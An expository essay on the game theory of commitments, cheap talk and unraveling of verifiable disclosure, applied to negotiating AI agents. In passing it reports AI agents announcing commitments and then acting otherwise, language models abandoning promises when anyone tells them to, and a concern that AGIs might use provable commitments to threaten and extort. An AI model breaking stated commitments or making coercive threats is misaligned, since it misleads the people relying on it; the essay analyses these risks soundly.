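# When Commitments Can Be Proven: What an Unproven Claim Reveals

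## What is the difference between claiming, making and proving a commitment?

In game theory, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future choices, making it impossible to back down or worse for the agent than following through. The agent can be a person, a company, a government, or a program that bargains on someone's behalf. Commitments are used in wage talks, lending, arms control and kidnapping, but they are hard to verify because anyone can claim to have no choice. Sellers face a similar problem when they claim their goods are good. In a well-known economic result called unraveling, buyers infer that a seller's goods are bad if the seller could prove they were good but doesn't. It is much less clear what to infer about an agent that says it has bound itself and could prove it, but offers no proof. The question has some practical importance now that developers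 are building AI agents that negotiate with each other.

### Why anyone would want fewer options

The textbook case is the game of chicken. Two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first wins 1 point and the second loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 1,000. If one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in plain view, that car can no longer swerve. The other driver then swerves, because losing 1 is better than losing 1,000.

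Removing the steering wheel works only if the oncoming driver sees it. If that driver happens to be looking at the radio, the missing wheel won't affect their decision, and there is a good chance that both cars will end up in the river. The Soviet government makes the same mistake in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. It builds and switches on a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but the attack comes before the announcement it had planned for a few days later.

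The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on moves of this kind, writing in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to get it for $16,000. Announcing that he won't go higher doesn't help if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, and he would rather walk away. Once the seller sees the bet, they can take $16,000 or keep the house.

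Schelling noticed a weakness in this device. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet, so the buyer stays bound only as long as the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 and reissued as Schelling (1980), which repeatedly discusses a different weakness, that the other side has to know about the commitment. A commitment that the seller cannot see and understand is, in Schelling's phrase, a "needless surrender of flexibility".

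Making a commitment before the other side knows about it can be worse than needless. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by post in a society where a signed final offer is absolutely binding. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they may bind themselves to incompatible prices and lose the sale. In another case, taken from a Japanese rail strike of 1957, workers sit down on the tracks to stop the trains. An engineer could respond by setting the throttle to slow and climbing down from the cab, leaving the strikers to get out of the way. They could defeat him by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they convince him they have done so before he leaves the cab.

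### Saying it, doing it, showing it

These cases involve three acts that ordinary speech doesn't distinguish. An agent can claim to be bound, which takes only words. It can bind itself, which changes what it will do when the time comes. And it can prove that it is bound, which gives the other side a reason to believe it. The driver who throws out the wheel in full view does the last two at once, which may be why people so easily miss the difference. Schelling separates them in a footnote on threats, where he explains that if the threatener binds himself before sending the message, the binding changes his true incentives, and the message, together with its evidence, is in effect only a warning.

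The word "credible" tends to blur the distinction again. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that the one making it will follow through. This definition includes a successful bluff but excludes a real commitment that nobody believes. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines an agent's commitment ability as the ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches the agent's own model. A bluffer fails that test even when others believe the bluff. The stricter definition is more useful here because the difficulty is telling bluffers from agents that have really committed.

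AI agents can already claim commitments in many ways without binding themselves. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent cannot keep. A promise is empty when no execution path open to the agent would carry out the promised act under the stated conditions and in time. For example, an assistant makes an empty commitment if it writes "a colleague will call you back" but has no way to get a colleague to call. The statement may be sincere, if that word applies, but it does not bind anyone to make the call.

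Other agents could keep their word but don't. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a paper on negotiation between AI agents, calls this "agreement abandonment", in which an agent publicly states what it will do, specifically enough for a partner to rely on it, and then acts otherwise without warning or renegotiation. In one illustration, the agent submits a final allocation of 4 silicon and 6 fiber without first revising what it had announced. The paper calls the announcement a commitment, as most people would. In the stricter sense it was a *bare claim*, a statement of commitment without proof, which an agent can make as easily when it is false as when it is true.

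### A demand for 70

A small example helps show how much a bare claim should count for. Its numbers and arithmetic are illustrative and come from no published study.

Two agents have 100 to divide. One, the demander, claims that it has bound itself to refuse anything less than 70. The other, the responder, can either yield or insist on an even split. If the responder yields, the demander gets 70 and the responder gets 30, whether or not the claim was true. If the responder insists on an even split, a bound demander refuses and both get nothing, while an unbound demander accepts 50.

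| | Demander is bound | Demander is unbound |
|---|---|---|
| Responder yields | 70 to demander, 30 to responder | 70 to demander, 30 to responder |
| Responder holds out | 0 each | 50 each |

The two agents meet only once, lying carries no penalty, and only the demander has any way of binding itself. When the responder holds out, the demander can gain 50 by settling, so to be bound it needs an arrangement that makes it forfeit more than 50 if it settles. A forfeit of 20 would not be enough. In a similar case, Schelling finds that a penalty below the critical size is just a loss that the player inflicts on himself.

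Write q for the probability, in the responder's eyes, that the demander is bound. Yielding brings the responder 30 for certain. Holding out brings 50 with probability 1 − q and nothing with probability q. The responder therefore yields when

30 ≥ 50(1 − q), that is, when q ≥ 0.4.

(At exactly 0.4 the two options are equally good. Let the responder yield.)

The threshold rises with the size of the demand. A demander that asked for 60 would need a q of only 0.2, and one that asked for 90 would need 0.8. The damage from a breakdown affects the threshold much more. If a breakdown would be catastrophic, a claim can succeed even when the other side thinks it is almost certainly false. In the game of chicken above, a driver who holds the road gains 1 if the oncoming driver is free to swerve and loses 1,000 if not, while a driver who swerves loses 1. Swerving is the better choice once the chance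 that the other driver is bound reaches 2 in 1,001, or roughly one in five hundred.

Back to the division of 100. Suppose the responder knows from experience that 20 demanders in every 100 are really bound. This 0.2 is its *prior* belief, the probability it assigns before it hears anything from the demander it is facing. Its *posterior* belief is the probability it assigns after hearing the claim, and that is the q which has to reach 0.4. Bayes' rule connects them. If p is the prior, b the chance that a bound demander makes the claim, and u the chance that an unbound one does, then

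q = pb / (pb + (1 − p)u).

We can set b at 1 because a bound demander has every reason to speak up. The claim then raises the responder's belief from 0.2 to 0.4 only if u is no higher than 0.375, which means more than three in five unbound demanders must stay silent.

Unbound demanders will make the claim too. An unbound demander gets 70 if it makes the claim and the responder believes it, and 50 if the responder doesn't believe it or if it says nothing. Lying is therefore the better choice whenever it has any chance of success. So u rises to 1, every demander makes the claim, and the posterior is 0.2, the same as the prior. Game theorists call this *cheap talk*, meaning communication that doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff, binds no one and can't be checked.

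Cheap talk can be informative. If two friends want to meet and one says "I'll be at the north gate", the other can believe it, because a lie would gain the speaker nothing. In the division of 100, however, bound and unbound demanders both want the responder to believe they are bound, so the claim doesn't help it tell them apart. Unbound demanders who make the claim can still get what they ask for. If half of all demanders were bound, holding out would bring the responder 25 on average, less than the 30 it would get by yielding, so it would yield to everyone who asked for 70. It would do so because of its prior belief that half of demanders are bound, which the claim would not have changed.

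With a prior of 0.2, making a commitment without being able to prove it is worse than not making one. The responder refuses the demand, so a demander that is bound and truthfully says so gets 0, while an unbound demander making the same statement gets 50.

### What evidence changes

Schelling observed in 1956 that it is easier to prove something true than something false. A healthy person can call on a reputable doctor, and a firm with high costs can open its audited books, while a liar may have nothing convincing to show. Schelling's house buyer therefore makes his statement true and then shows that it is true, instead of trying to argue.

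A *proof* here is evidence that a bound agent can show and, in the ideal case, an unbound agent cannot. In that case, u is zero in Bayes' rule, so q becomes 1 however low the prior was. A responder that thought only one demander in a thousand was bound would still yield to a demander that proved its commitment, provided the responder saw and understood the evidence.

In the running example, suppose that every bound demander shows its proof and that the responder holds out against the others. Each bound demander then gets 70 instead of 0. The responder gets 30 from the bound fifth and 50 from the rest, for an average of 46, compared with 40 when it held out against everyone. Both gain because bargaining with bound demanders no longer breaks down.

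That comparison assumes that one in five demanders is bound, but that share may rise. A demander that binds itself and proves it gets 70, while one that does neither gets 50, so demanders have a reason to bind themselves if doing so is easy. If they all did, the responder would receive 30 every time, which is less than it got before any proof existed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use" for this sort of reason, since it can support cooperation but also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

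### A promise to deliver

The cooperative side deserves its own example. A buyer must pay 50 in advance for goods that are worth 80 to the buyer and cost the seller 30 to supply. The seller promises to deliver. A bound seller delivers, which leaves the buyer 30 better off and the seller 20. An unbound seller keeps the money, and the buyer has lost 50. If q is now the probability that the seller is bound, the buyer pays when

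80q − 50 ≥ 0, that is, when q ≥ 0.625.

(These figures are also illustrative.) Honest and dishonest sellers both say "I'll deliver", so again the promise doesn't change the buyer's belief. If the buyer's prior is too low, the sale falls through, and an honest seller loses a deal that both sides wanted. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify non-credible commitments as a well-known reason autonomous agents fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them. In their experiments, agents that learned when to commit voluntarily to proposed plans earned higher returns than agents using the comparison methods.

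The payoffs have the same general shape as before, but the buyer wants the promise to be real, whereas the responder facing a demand for 70 would much prefer the claim to be false. Schelling points out that corporations have a "right" to be sued, without which they would struggle to borrow money. In his darker case, a kidnapper would like to release a prisoner, who would gladly promise not to inform. Both want that promise to hold, but they may search desperately for a way to make it binding and find none.

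Where a method of proof exists, shared interest makes proof easier to arrange. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts as commitment devices that software agents might use, either through existing human institutions or in versions designed for agents. Many such devices need some cooperation from the party to be convinced. A buyer will usually cooperate, but the target of a threat has much less reason to. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* therefore suggests that threats and cooperative promises may require quite different mechanisms. A kidnapper, for example, cannot use an enforceable legal contract to commit to killing hostages.

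Commitments also differ in who can undo them. A demander's commitment is useless if the responder can cancel it, whereas the person who receives a promise can release the promiser from it. Language models seem unreliable at judging who can release them. In the scripted workplace chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller models kept promises even after the person they owed had released them, while larger models, or those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. The setting is synthetic and most runs used a single sample, so the pattern may not carry over to deployed agents. If it does, a buyer would need to know whose instructions could stop the seller's agent from delivering, as well as whether the agent had promised to deliver.

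## Why does silence count against a seller who could prove quality?

Economists worked out the unraveling result around 1980. Under the conditions they assumed, buyers should treat a seller that offers no proof of quality as the worst possible seller, rather than suppose that its goods are merely average.

That result is stronger than one might expect. If nobody can prove anything, buyers will pay only for average quality, and the owner of a good used car gets no more for it than the owner of a bad one. Economists call this the lemons problem. Being able to prove quality helps sellers with the best goods, but a seller with poor goods might seem able to keep quiet and still pass for average.

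### Five sellers

Suppose a market has five sellers, whose goods have quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each seller knows its good's quality and can prove it for free. Buyers know there is one good of each quality, but without proof they can't tell which is which. They pay the expected quality, so a good that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 2 sells for 1.5.

If all five sellers stay silent, each gets the average, which is 3. The sellers of quality 4 and 5 can get more by proving their quality. Once they do, buyers know that a silent seller has quality 1, 2 or 3, and the price of an unproven good drops to 2. The seller of quality 3 now gains by disclosing too. Once it does, the price drops to 1.5, so the seller of quality 2 discloses as well. The last seller gets 1 whether it discloses or not.

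| Sellers still silent | Price of an unproven good | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

This is unraveling. One seller still says nothing, but buyers know its quality as surely as if it had shown them proof.

The result doesn't depend on how common good sellers are. Suppose that 96 goods in every 100 have quality 5, and one each has quality 1, 2, 3 and 4. If no one proved quality, an unproven good would be worth 4.9 on average, but a seller of quality 5 can still get 5 by proving it. When all of them do, the average among the rest is 2.5, so sellers of quality 3 and 4 disclose, then those of quality 2, and the seller of quality 1 is alone again. The prior belief determined the outcome in the division of 100 without proof, but here it affects only the steps by which sellers disclose.

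Buyers who can think the process through will pay 1 for an unproven good on the first day, and sellers who expect this will disclose the same day, so the rounds don't have to happen one after another.

### Why no mixed group can stay silent

The example generalises to any group of silent sellers whose goods differ in quality. Buyers can't tell the sellers apart, so they pay them all the same price, which is an average of what the goods are worth. The best good in the group is worth more than that, and its seller could earn more by proving this, so that seller wouldn't have stayed silent. A group of silent sellers therefore can't contain more than one quality.

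A silent group can therefore contain only one quality, and it has to be the lowest. If only the seller of quality 3 kept quiet, buyers would pay 3 for a silent seller's product, and the sellers of quality 1 and 2 would stop disclosing so they could get that price too.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, proved the result for a monopolist. He considered the competitive case "reasonably obvious", because a good seller that buyers lump together with bad ones can disclose and get a higher price. A monopolist has no rivals to distinguish itself from, and a firm selling a new product may face customers with no experience of it. Grossman also assumed that customers would never deal with the firm again, which gives it the strongest reason to mislead them. His customers can't have learned from past sales what silence usually means,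 so they have to work it out from what the seller would want to do.

The proof treats the five sellers as five qualities that a single seller might turn out to have. Buyers would pay pᵢ for quality i if they knew it for certain. A seller of quality i can always prove its quality and collect pᵢ, so whatever it chooses to disclose must bring in at least that much. Suppose the seller would make the same statement whether its quality were i or some lower quality j. As a monopolist, it charges the most buyers will pay, so buyers break even on average across the two cases. They therefore pay less than pᵢ when the quality is i and more than pⱼ when it is j. But a seller of quality i could have collected pᵢ by proving its quality.

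Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion by comparing averages. He noted that the argument was essentially Grossman's, but he presented it as a "persuasion game", in which an interested party selects the information a decision-maker sees. A salesman on commission has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but can't misreport them, and the buyer then decides how many units to order.

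Whatever the data are, the salesman's report must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as full disclosure would, because otherwise the salesman would have disclosed everything. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. A buyer who reasons correctly is also right on average, so the estimates can't be too high either. In the five-seller market, no seller accepts a price below the quality of its good, and prices and qualities both average 3, so each price must equal the quality of the good.

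Milgrom's version doesn't require the silent group to have a best member, which helps when quality varies continuously. For example, a group containing every quality below 3, but not 3 itself, has no best member, but it still has members above its average.

### Assuming the worst

Sellers can also say something true but vague, instead of disclosing everything or staying silent. In Grossman's example, a seller has boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may print the exact number on the box, print a minimum, or print nothing, but may not lie. Buyers should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

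This suggests that buyers should assume the worst quality that fits what the seller has proven. If one of the five sellers proved only that its quality was 2, 4 or 5, buyers would pay 2. Grossman showed that this assumption is correct when buyers act on it. Any seller better than the worst case then does best to prove more, so only a seller whose quality is the worst case is content to leave its statement vague. Milgrom described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

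Sceptical buyers also give no weight to claims that come without proof. Grossman restricted his model to truthful statements, but he explained that allowing unbacked ones would make no difference. When buyers can check a statement for free after the sale, an honest seller loses nothing by guaranteeing it. Buyers would therefore assume that a seller who gave no guarantee was lying, and treat that seller as if it had said nothing.

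An unsophisticated buyer could in principle get the right answer by using this policy as a rule of thumb. The buyer has to know which qualities are possible, how they rank, and that the seller could have proven more, but doesn't need to know how common each quality is or follow the rounds of unraveling. If proofs are reliable, a buyer who pays only for the worst case never pays more than the goods are worth, even when a seller withholds good news by mistake.

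Such a buyer may not think of the rule, however. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied when a decision-maker can learn everything relevant from people who have a stake in the decision. They found that competition between informants may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the informants' preferences. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough, though it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication when the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a trial, for example, a juror who never thinks to ask what the prosecutor left out may still hear it from the defence.

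The condition about being well informed also matters in ordinary purchases. Grossman pointed out that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer may have no idea what to ask about. A buyer who has never thought about the drains, for example, won't be suspicious when the seller doesn't mention them. Grossman suggested that this is why laws require sellers to disclose all material facts. He argued that such a law adds nothing useful when the relevant facts are few, specific and free to disclose, because buyers can simply ask.

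### Guaranteeing the outcome

Some kinds of quality are too hard to describe or check. A doctor may know she is the best in the country but have no affordable way to prove it to a patient. Grossman's second model covers these cases by having sellers offer a warranty against an outcome everyone can observe.

Suppose a car is worth 10 to its buyer if it runs and 4 if it breaks down. A sound car breaks down one time in ten, and a shoddy car breaks down half the time. A seller charges 10 and promises to pay 6 if the car breaks down. Either way, the buyer ends up with something worth 10, so the quality of the car no longer matters to them. After the expected payouts, the seller earns 9.4 on a sound car and 7 on a shoddy one.

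Suppose a seller offers a car for 8 with no warranty. The seller of a sound car would lose 1.4 by switching to this offer, while the seller of a shoddy car would gain 1, so the buyer can infer that the car is shoddy. A shoddy car without a warranty is worth 7 on average, or less to someone who dislikes risk, so the buyer should refuse.

All sellers in this model end up offering the full warranty. Buyers can't tell from the warranty which cars are sound, but they no longer need to know. The model assumes that buyers can't cause breakdowns through carelessness. Grossman doubted that carelessness fully explained why warranties weren't more common, and remarked that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the firm that sold burglar alarms.

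### What the argument takes for granted

Unraveling is a strong prediction, and in practice it often fails, according to the review of evidence by Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. The logic of the proof is sound, so when sellers with good evidence stay silent, at least one of its assumptions must be false. There are seven:

1. The seller has the evidence, and buyers know it does. This is what allows buyers to treat silence as a choice. Milgrom assumed, in effect, that the buyer could even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, notes that unraveling fails when buyers are unsure how much evidence a seller has and the seller can't prove that it has no more.
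2. Disclosure is free. The seller of quality 2 discloses in order to raise its price from 1.5 to 2, so any cost above 0.5 would keep it silent.
3. Nobody can forge the evidence. A seller that leaves the silent group gets a better price only because worse sellers can't produce the same proof.
4. Every seller can separate itself from all worse ones. The best silent seller has to be able to leave the group without taking others along. It doesn't have to prove its exact quality, since "at least 4" is enough for a seller of quality 4. But if the only certificate available showed that quality was 3 or higher, the top three sellers would all get 4, the bottom two would get 1.5, and the process would stop there.
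5. All sellers want buyers to think better of them. The proof assumes that a seller will leave the silent group whenever its quality is above the group's average. A firm that preferred to look ordinary, perhaps to avoid attracting competitors, might stay.
6. A better opinion always brings a better response. Each seller that discloses does so because buyers will then pay it strictly more.
7. Buyers see the evidence and reason correctly. They have to pay more for proven quality and also cut the price of silence each time better sellers leave the group.

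The assumption about a better response is easy to overlook because prices can usually rise a little when buyers' opinions do. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that full disclosure is no longer guaranteed when the receiver has a limited set of actions, such as buying or not buying. Suppose the five sellers must all charge 2.5, and a buyer will take any good whose expected quality is at least that high. An unproven good has an expected quality of 3, so the buyer takes it. The seller of quality 5 gains nothing by disclosing because it already makes the sale. All five can stay silent, and those with quality 1 and 2 make sales they would lose if the buyer knew their quality.

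A different outcome is possible at the same price. If the buyer assumes that any silent seller has quality 1, it refuses unproven goods, and the sellers of quality 3, 4 and 5 disclose to make a sale. In both outcomes, nobody can do better by changing course alone, so the basic theory doesn't determine which will occur. With a flexible price, scepticism was the only attitude that could last, but here these sellers disclose only if the buyer is sceptical from the start.

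Even a buyer that can vary its response has to take account of what it sees. Milgrom found an outcome in which the buyer orders the same quantity whatever the salesman reports, and the salesman reports nothing useful. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome. But it depends on the buyer ignoring precise and relevant evidence if any arrives. Milgrom thought this unreasonable and ruled out the outcome by requiring the buyer to act in its own interest after every possible report, including reports it didn't expect.

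He also considered a buyer who is willing to look at the data but can take in only some of it. For example, if there are ten test results and the buyer has time for three, the salesman reports the three most favourable. The buyer then assumes that each of the other seven is no better than the worst of the three. The buyer is as suspicious as before, but no longer learns everything the salesman knows.

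## Does the same reasoning apply to commitments?

Unraveling carries over to commitments when few demanders are bound. It can fail when many are, because bound demanders have no reason to prove anything to a responder that already yields to unproven claims. Unlike quality, a commitment is something an agent can choose to have, which changes what a responder can infer from silence and who gains from proof. No published model seems to cover the whole case. The arithmetic here is illustrative and extends the division of 100. It assumes that bound demanders can prove their commitment without giving anything up and that unbound ones can't fake the proof.

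### When few demanders are bound

When 20 of every 100 demanders are bound, the responder refuses to give in to any demander who offers no proof, because at most one in five silent demanders is bound. Bound demanders therefore prove their commitment, and only unbound ones stay silent. As before, this raises the responder's average from 40 to 46.

This takes only one step because there are two kinds of demander, whereas the market with five qualities needed several. It is also the only stable outcome. If some bound demanders stayed silent, the responder would still hold out against the silent group, and each bound demander in that group could go from 0 to 70 by showing its proof.

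### When half of them are bound

If half of demanders are bound, the responder yields to everyone even without proof, because holding out would bring it only 25 on average. A bound demander therefore gets 70 whether or not it proves its commitment.

A bound demander may as well stay silent. If all the others do too, the responder can't tell from silence who is bound and keeps yielding, and unbound demanders keep collecting 70. Nobody can do better by changing course alone, so the outcome is stable even though proof is free and perfect.

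But in another stable outcome, the responder assumes that silent demanders are unbound and holds out against them, so every bound demander shows its proof to avoid a breakdown. The responder averages 40 instead of 30, and unbound demanders get 50 instead of 70. Bound demanders, the only agents with proof to show, get 70 in both outcomes and so have no reason to prefer either.

The change from one outcome to the other could be abrupt. If 16 of the 50 bound demanders prove their commitment, 34 of the remaining 84 are bound, just over 0.4, and the responder still yields to them. If one more proves it, the share falls to 33 in 83, just under 0.4. The responder then stops yielding to silent demanders, and all the other bound demanders need to prove their commitment too.

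There is some reason to expect bound demanders to prove their commitments. Proof never hurts them if it is free, and it helps if the responder is less trusting than expected. For example, if one responder in a hundred mistakenly held out against silent demanders, a silent bound demander would average 69.3, slightly less than the 70 it could get with proof. That difference would be enough to make every bound demander disclose if proof were free. But if proof cost 1, it would not be worth using to avoid a loss of 0.7.

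The responder could also ask for proof, but its statement that it yields only to proof is itself unproven. If every demander ignored the request, the responder would still do better to yield. The request works only if bound demanders expect that ignoring it would make the responder less likely to believe them.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) finds the same multiplicity in markets like the earlier one with a fixed price. Sellers in these markets can also conceal their quality by making a vague statement instead of staying silent. In the simplest case of the paper's main example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer takes a good only if its expected quality is at least ¾. All sellers above ½ can make the sale by truthfully stating that their quality is at least ½, since their average quality is ¾.

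Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of their model, and the one the buyer prefers. Shishkin and colleagues point out that voluntary disclosure can therefore leave the buyer much worse off than mandatory disclosure. In the division of 100, a responder that had been yielding to everyone would gain 10 per meeting from a rule requiring demanders to prove their commitments.

### Responses that vary with belief

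Bound demanders lack a reason to disclose because the responder can only yield or hold out. Once it believes a demander is 40% likely to be bound, it yields, and further evidence that the demander is bound doesn't change that. If the demander's result kept improving as the responder became more confident, bound demanders would again have a reason to disclose.

The promise to deliver is the simplest example. Suppose the goods are worth 80 to the buyer, 80% of sellers are bound, and the buyer must pay exactly 50 in advance. The buyer pays without proof because the chance of delivery is above 0.625, so a bound seller gains nothing by proving its promise. If the buyer instead pays whatever the promise is worth, an unproven promise brings 64 and a proven one brings 80. Every bound seller then offers proof, and an unproven promise becomes worthless.

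Threats can work in a similar way if the demander doesn't know how easily the responder will give in. Suppose each responder has a fallback worth between 0 and 30 if the talks fail, with every value equally likely. A responder with a fallback of 10 yields only when q, the probability that the demander is bound, is at least 0.5, and one with a fallback of 25 yields only when q is at least 0.8. If half of demanders are bound, only a third of responders yield to an unproven claim. A bound demander without proof therefore gets 70 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, or about 23 on average. With proof, it gets 70 every time. Each responder still either yields or refuses, but bound demanders now do strictly better by proving their commitment, because any doubt leaves some responders unwilling to yield.

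Simply giving the responder more options may not help. In a version of the example by Shishkin and colleagues, the buyer can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on, and sellers can still withhold information. Sellers whose quality is a little above ¼ can even end up in the same group as the best sellers by truthfully stating that their quality lies in one of two separate ranges.

In bargaining, demanders may have no reason to prove their commitments even when the responder can offer any amount. Suppose a demander and a responder are dividing 100, and the responder makes one final offer. A third of demanders are unbound and will take 50, a third are bound to refuse less than 60, and a third less than 70. Offering 70 always succeeds and leaves the responder 30. Offering 60 succeeds two times in three and leaves it about 27 on average, while offering 50 leaves it about 17. So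 the responder offers everyone 70, and no demander gains by proving anything. A seller's price can keep rising as buyers become more confident, but a demander bound to refuse less than 70 never gets more than 70, however firmly the responder believes in the commitment.

### Choosing to be bound

These examples treat the share of bound demanders as fixed, as a used car's quality is by the time it is for sale. That is reasonable for an agent whose owner bound it long ago for some other purpose. But many commitments are made as part of the bargaining. Schelling's house buyer, for example, made his bet so that the seller would accept $16,000.

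Suppose each demander can secretly bind itself at a cost k, which covers expenses such as legal fees and is separate from the amount it would forfeit by backing down. Suppose also that it can't prove the commitment. Every demander makes the same claim, so the responder can't tell which ones are bound. If the responder yields, a bound demander gets 70 − k and an unbound one gets 70. If the responder holds out, a bound demander loses k and an unbound one gets 50. Demanders do better unbound in both cases, so none pays to bind itself. The responder expects this, and they split the 100 evenly.

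Once proof is available, a demander that binds itself and proves it gets 70 − k, while one that doesn't gets 50. It binds itself when

70 − k > 50, that is, when k < 20.

If k were 5 for everyone, all demanders would bind themselves and the responder would get 30 every time. If k were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, one demander in five would bind itself, and the responder would average 46.

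The responder gets 46, as in the first case. There, some demanders were bound regardless, and proof raised the responder's payoff from 40 by preventing breakdowns. Here the payoff falls from 50, because demanders can choose whether to be bound and some do so only because proof is available.

| | Demanders that are bound once proof exists | Demanders that are not | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
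| 20% bound already | 0 → 70 | 50 → 50 | 40 → 46 |
| 50% bound already, responder stays trusting | 70 → 70 | 70 → 70 | 30 → 30 |
| 50% bound already, responder becomes sceptical | 70 → 70 | 70 → 50 | 30 → 40 |
| Binding is a choice, and k is below 20 for one in five | 50 → 70 − k | 50 → 50 | 50 → 46 |

Each cell gives the payoff before and after proof becomes available. In the last row, those who bind themselves spend 10 on average to gain 20. Averaged over all meetings, the demanders' gain is 2 and the responder's loss is 4. The difference of 2 is the money spent on binding, which an even split would have saved.

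For promises, the same choice helps both sides. Without proof, no seller in the delivery example would pay to bind itself, so no buyer would pay in advance and there would be no trade. With proof, a seller binds itself if k is below 20, earns 20 − k, and leaves the buyer 30 better off.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises a related concern about artificial general intelligences (AGIs). They might let others inspect copies of them to find out what commitments they have in place, but the added credibility could embolden them to threaten more often and lead to greater losses overall. In the division of 100, perfect proof prevents every breakdown, so the responder loses money but no bound demander has to carry out its threat. Greater losses become possible when proof sometimes fails to convince, or when both sides bind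 themselves.

### Why silence can mean more when commitment is a choice

A demander that pays k to commit and then hides its commitment is worse off than if it had never committed, whether or not the responder yields. A demander that commits only to win the negotiation therefore intends to show its proof. This holds even when the responder can only say yes or no.

It also rules out the stable silence in the case where half of demanders are bound. If the responder yielded to bare claims, demanders would claim to be bound without paying for the commitment. The share of bound demanders would then fall below 40%, and the responder would stop yielding. Silence is therefore stronger evidence against a commitment that an agent would have had to buy for this negotiation than against one it might have acquired earlier for other reasons.

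In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2024) proves a result with a similar logic. A sender secretly chooses what to find out about an uncertain fact, then reports to a receiver, with limits on how far it can misreport. If the sender can prove something that gets it a better outcome than the receiver's prior belief would, the receiver learns everything the sender found out. This is true even if the available proofs are too coarse to separate every finding from worse ones. Such coarse proofs would usually stop unraveling if the sender's information were given in advance.

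The sender has no reason to seek better findings than its message requires. Its possible findings must average out to the prior, so a very favourable one must come with a greater chance of unfavourable ones. If a modest finding would support the same message, the sender does better to aim for it, because it can reach it more often. The demander likewise has no reason to bind itself to a commitment that it won't show. Escudé also finds that when the sender can't prove anything better than the prior, one of its best equilibria is to learn and report nothing, much as demanders without proof don't bind themselves. But the theorem is about choosing information, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that chooses to restrict its own conduct.

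Some evidence is about behaviour that people can still change. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, describes an insurance programme that gave drivers up to 25% off their premiums if they let a device record their driving and the record was good. One customer said he behaved better because he knew the device was there. The device gave him evidence of careful driving and a reason to drive carefully, although he could still slam on the brakes if he was willing to lose the discount. Peppet worries that insurers will eventually treat a refusal to install the device as an admission of bad driving. That would be a fair inference about some drivers, but others may just dislike being watched.

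### What a silent agent might still do

If proof is free and perfect and the demander has a reason to use it, silence shows that the demander has no commitment it could prove, but the demander may still refuse to back down. A car buyer mainly wants to know the car's quality, and the seller's silence reveals it. The responder wants to know whether the demander will refuse an even split, and a commitment is only one possible reason for refusing.

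The demander might find 50 insulting, or worry that other responders will hear that it settled. It might also bind itself an hour later, after the responder has concluded that it is free to settle. Clifton considers the extreme case of an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept a settlement it doesn't prefer. Such an agent behaves as if it had made a commitment, even though it never chose to make one.

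How much this matters depends on how many silent demanders would refuse. If one in ten would, holding out brings the responder 45 on average, and it should keep holding out. If half would, holding out brings only 25, so it should yield even though it knows none of them is bound. The 0.4 threshold applies to the chance of refusal, which equals the chance of commitment only because the original example assumes that every unbound demander settles.

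A seller who offers no guarantee may still deliver out of honesty. If seven in ten such sellers would, a buyer who pays 50 in advance gains 6 on average. A buyer who rejects every unproven promise would avoid being cheated but miss this profitable trade.

### Emotions as a kind of commitment

The closest precedent for applying unraveling to commitments is probably the economist Robert Frank's work on people who keep promises or carry out threats because of how they feel. In an example from *Passions Within Reason* (Frank 1988), Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, and Jones has no reason to build a reputation for toughness because he is about to move to a distant city. Smith can steal the briefcase safely if Jones cares only about money, but he leaves it alone if he knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court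 anyway.

Frank makes the same point about bargaining. People known to hate unfair deals can credibly threaten to walk away from one, even when accepting it would serve their interests. Someone with this temperament who makes a demand would be bound to it without a contract or forfeit. Guilt can also bind people to their promises by making them unwilling to cheat. But these feelings are useful only if other people can notice them. Frank considers this requirement central and writes that earlier authors, including Schelling, had not dealt with it.

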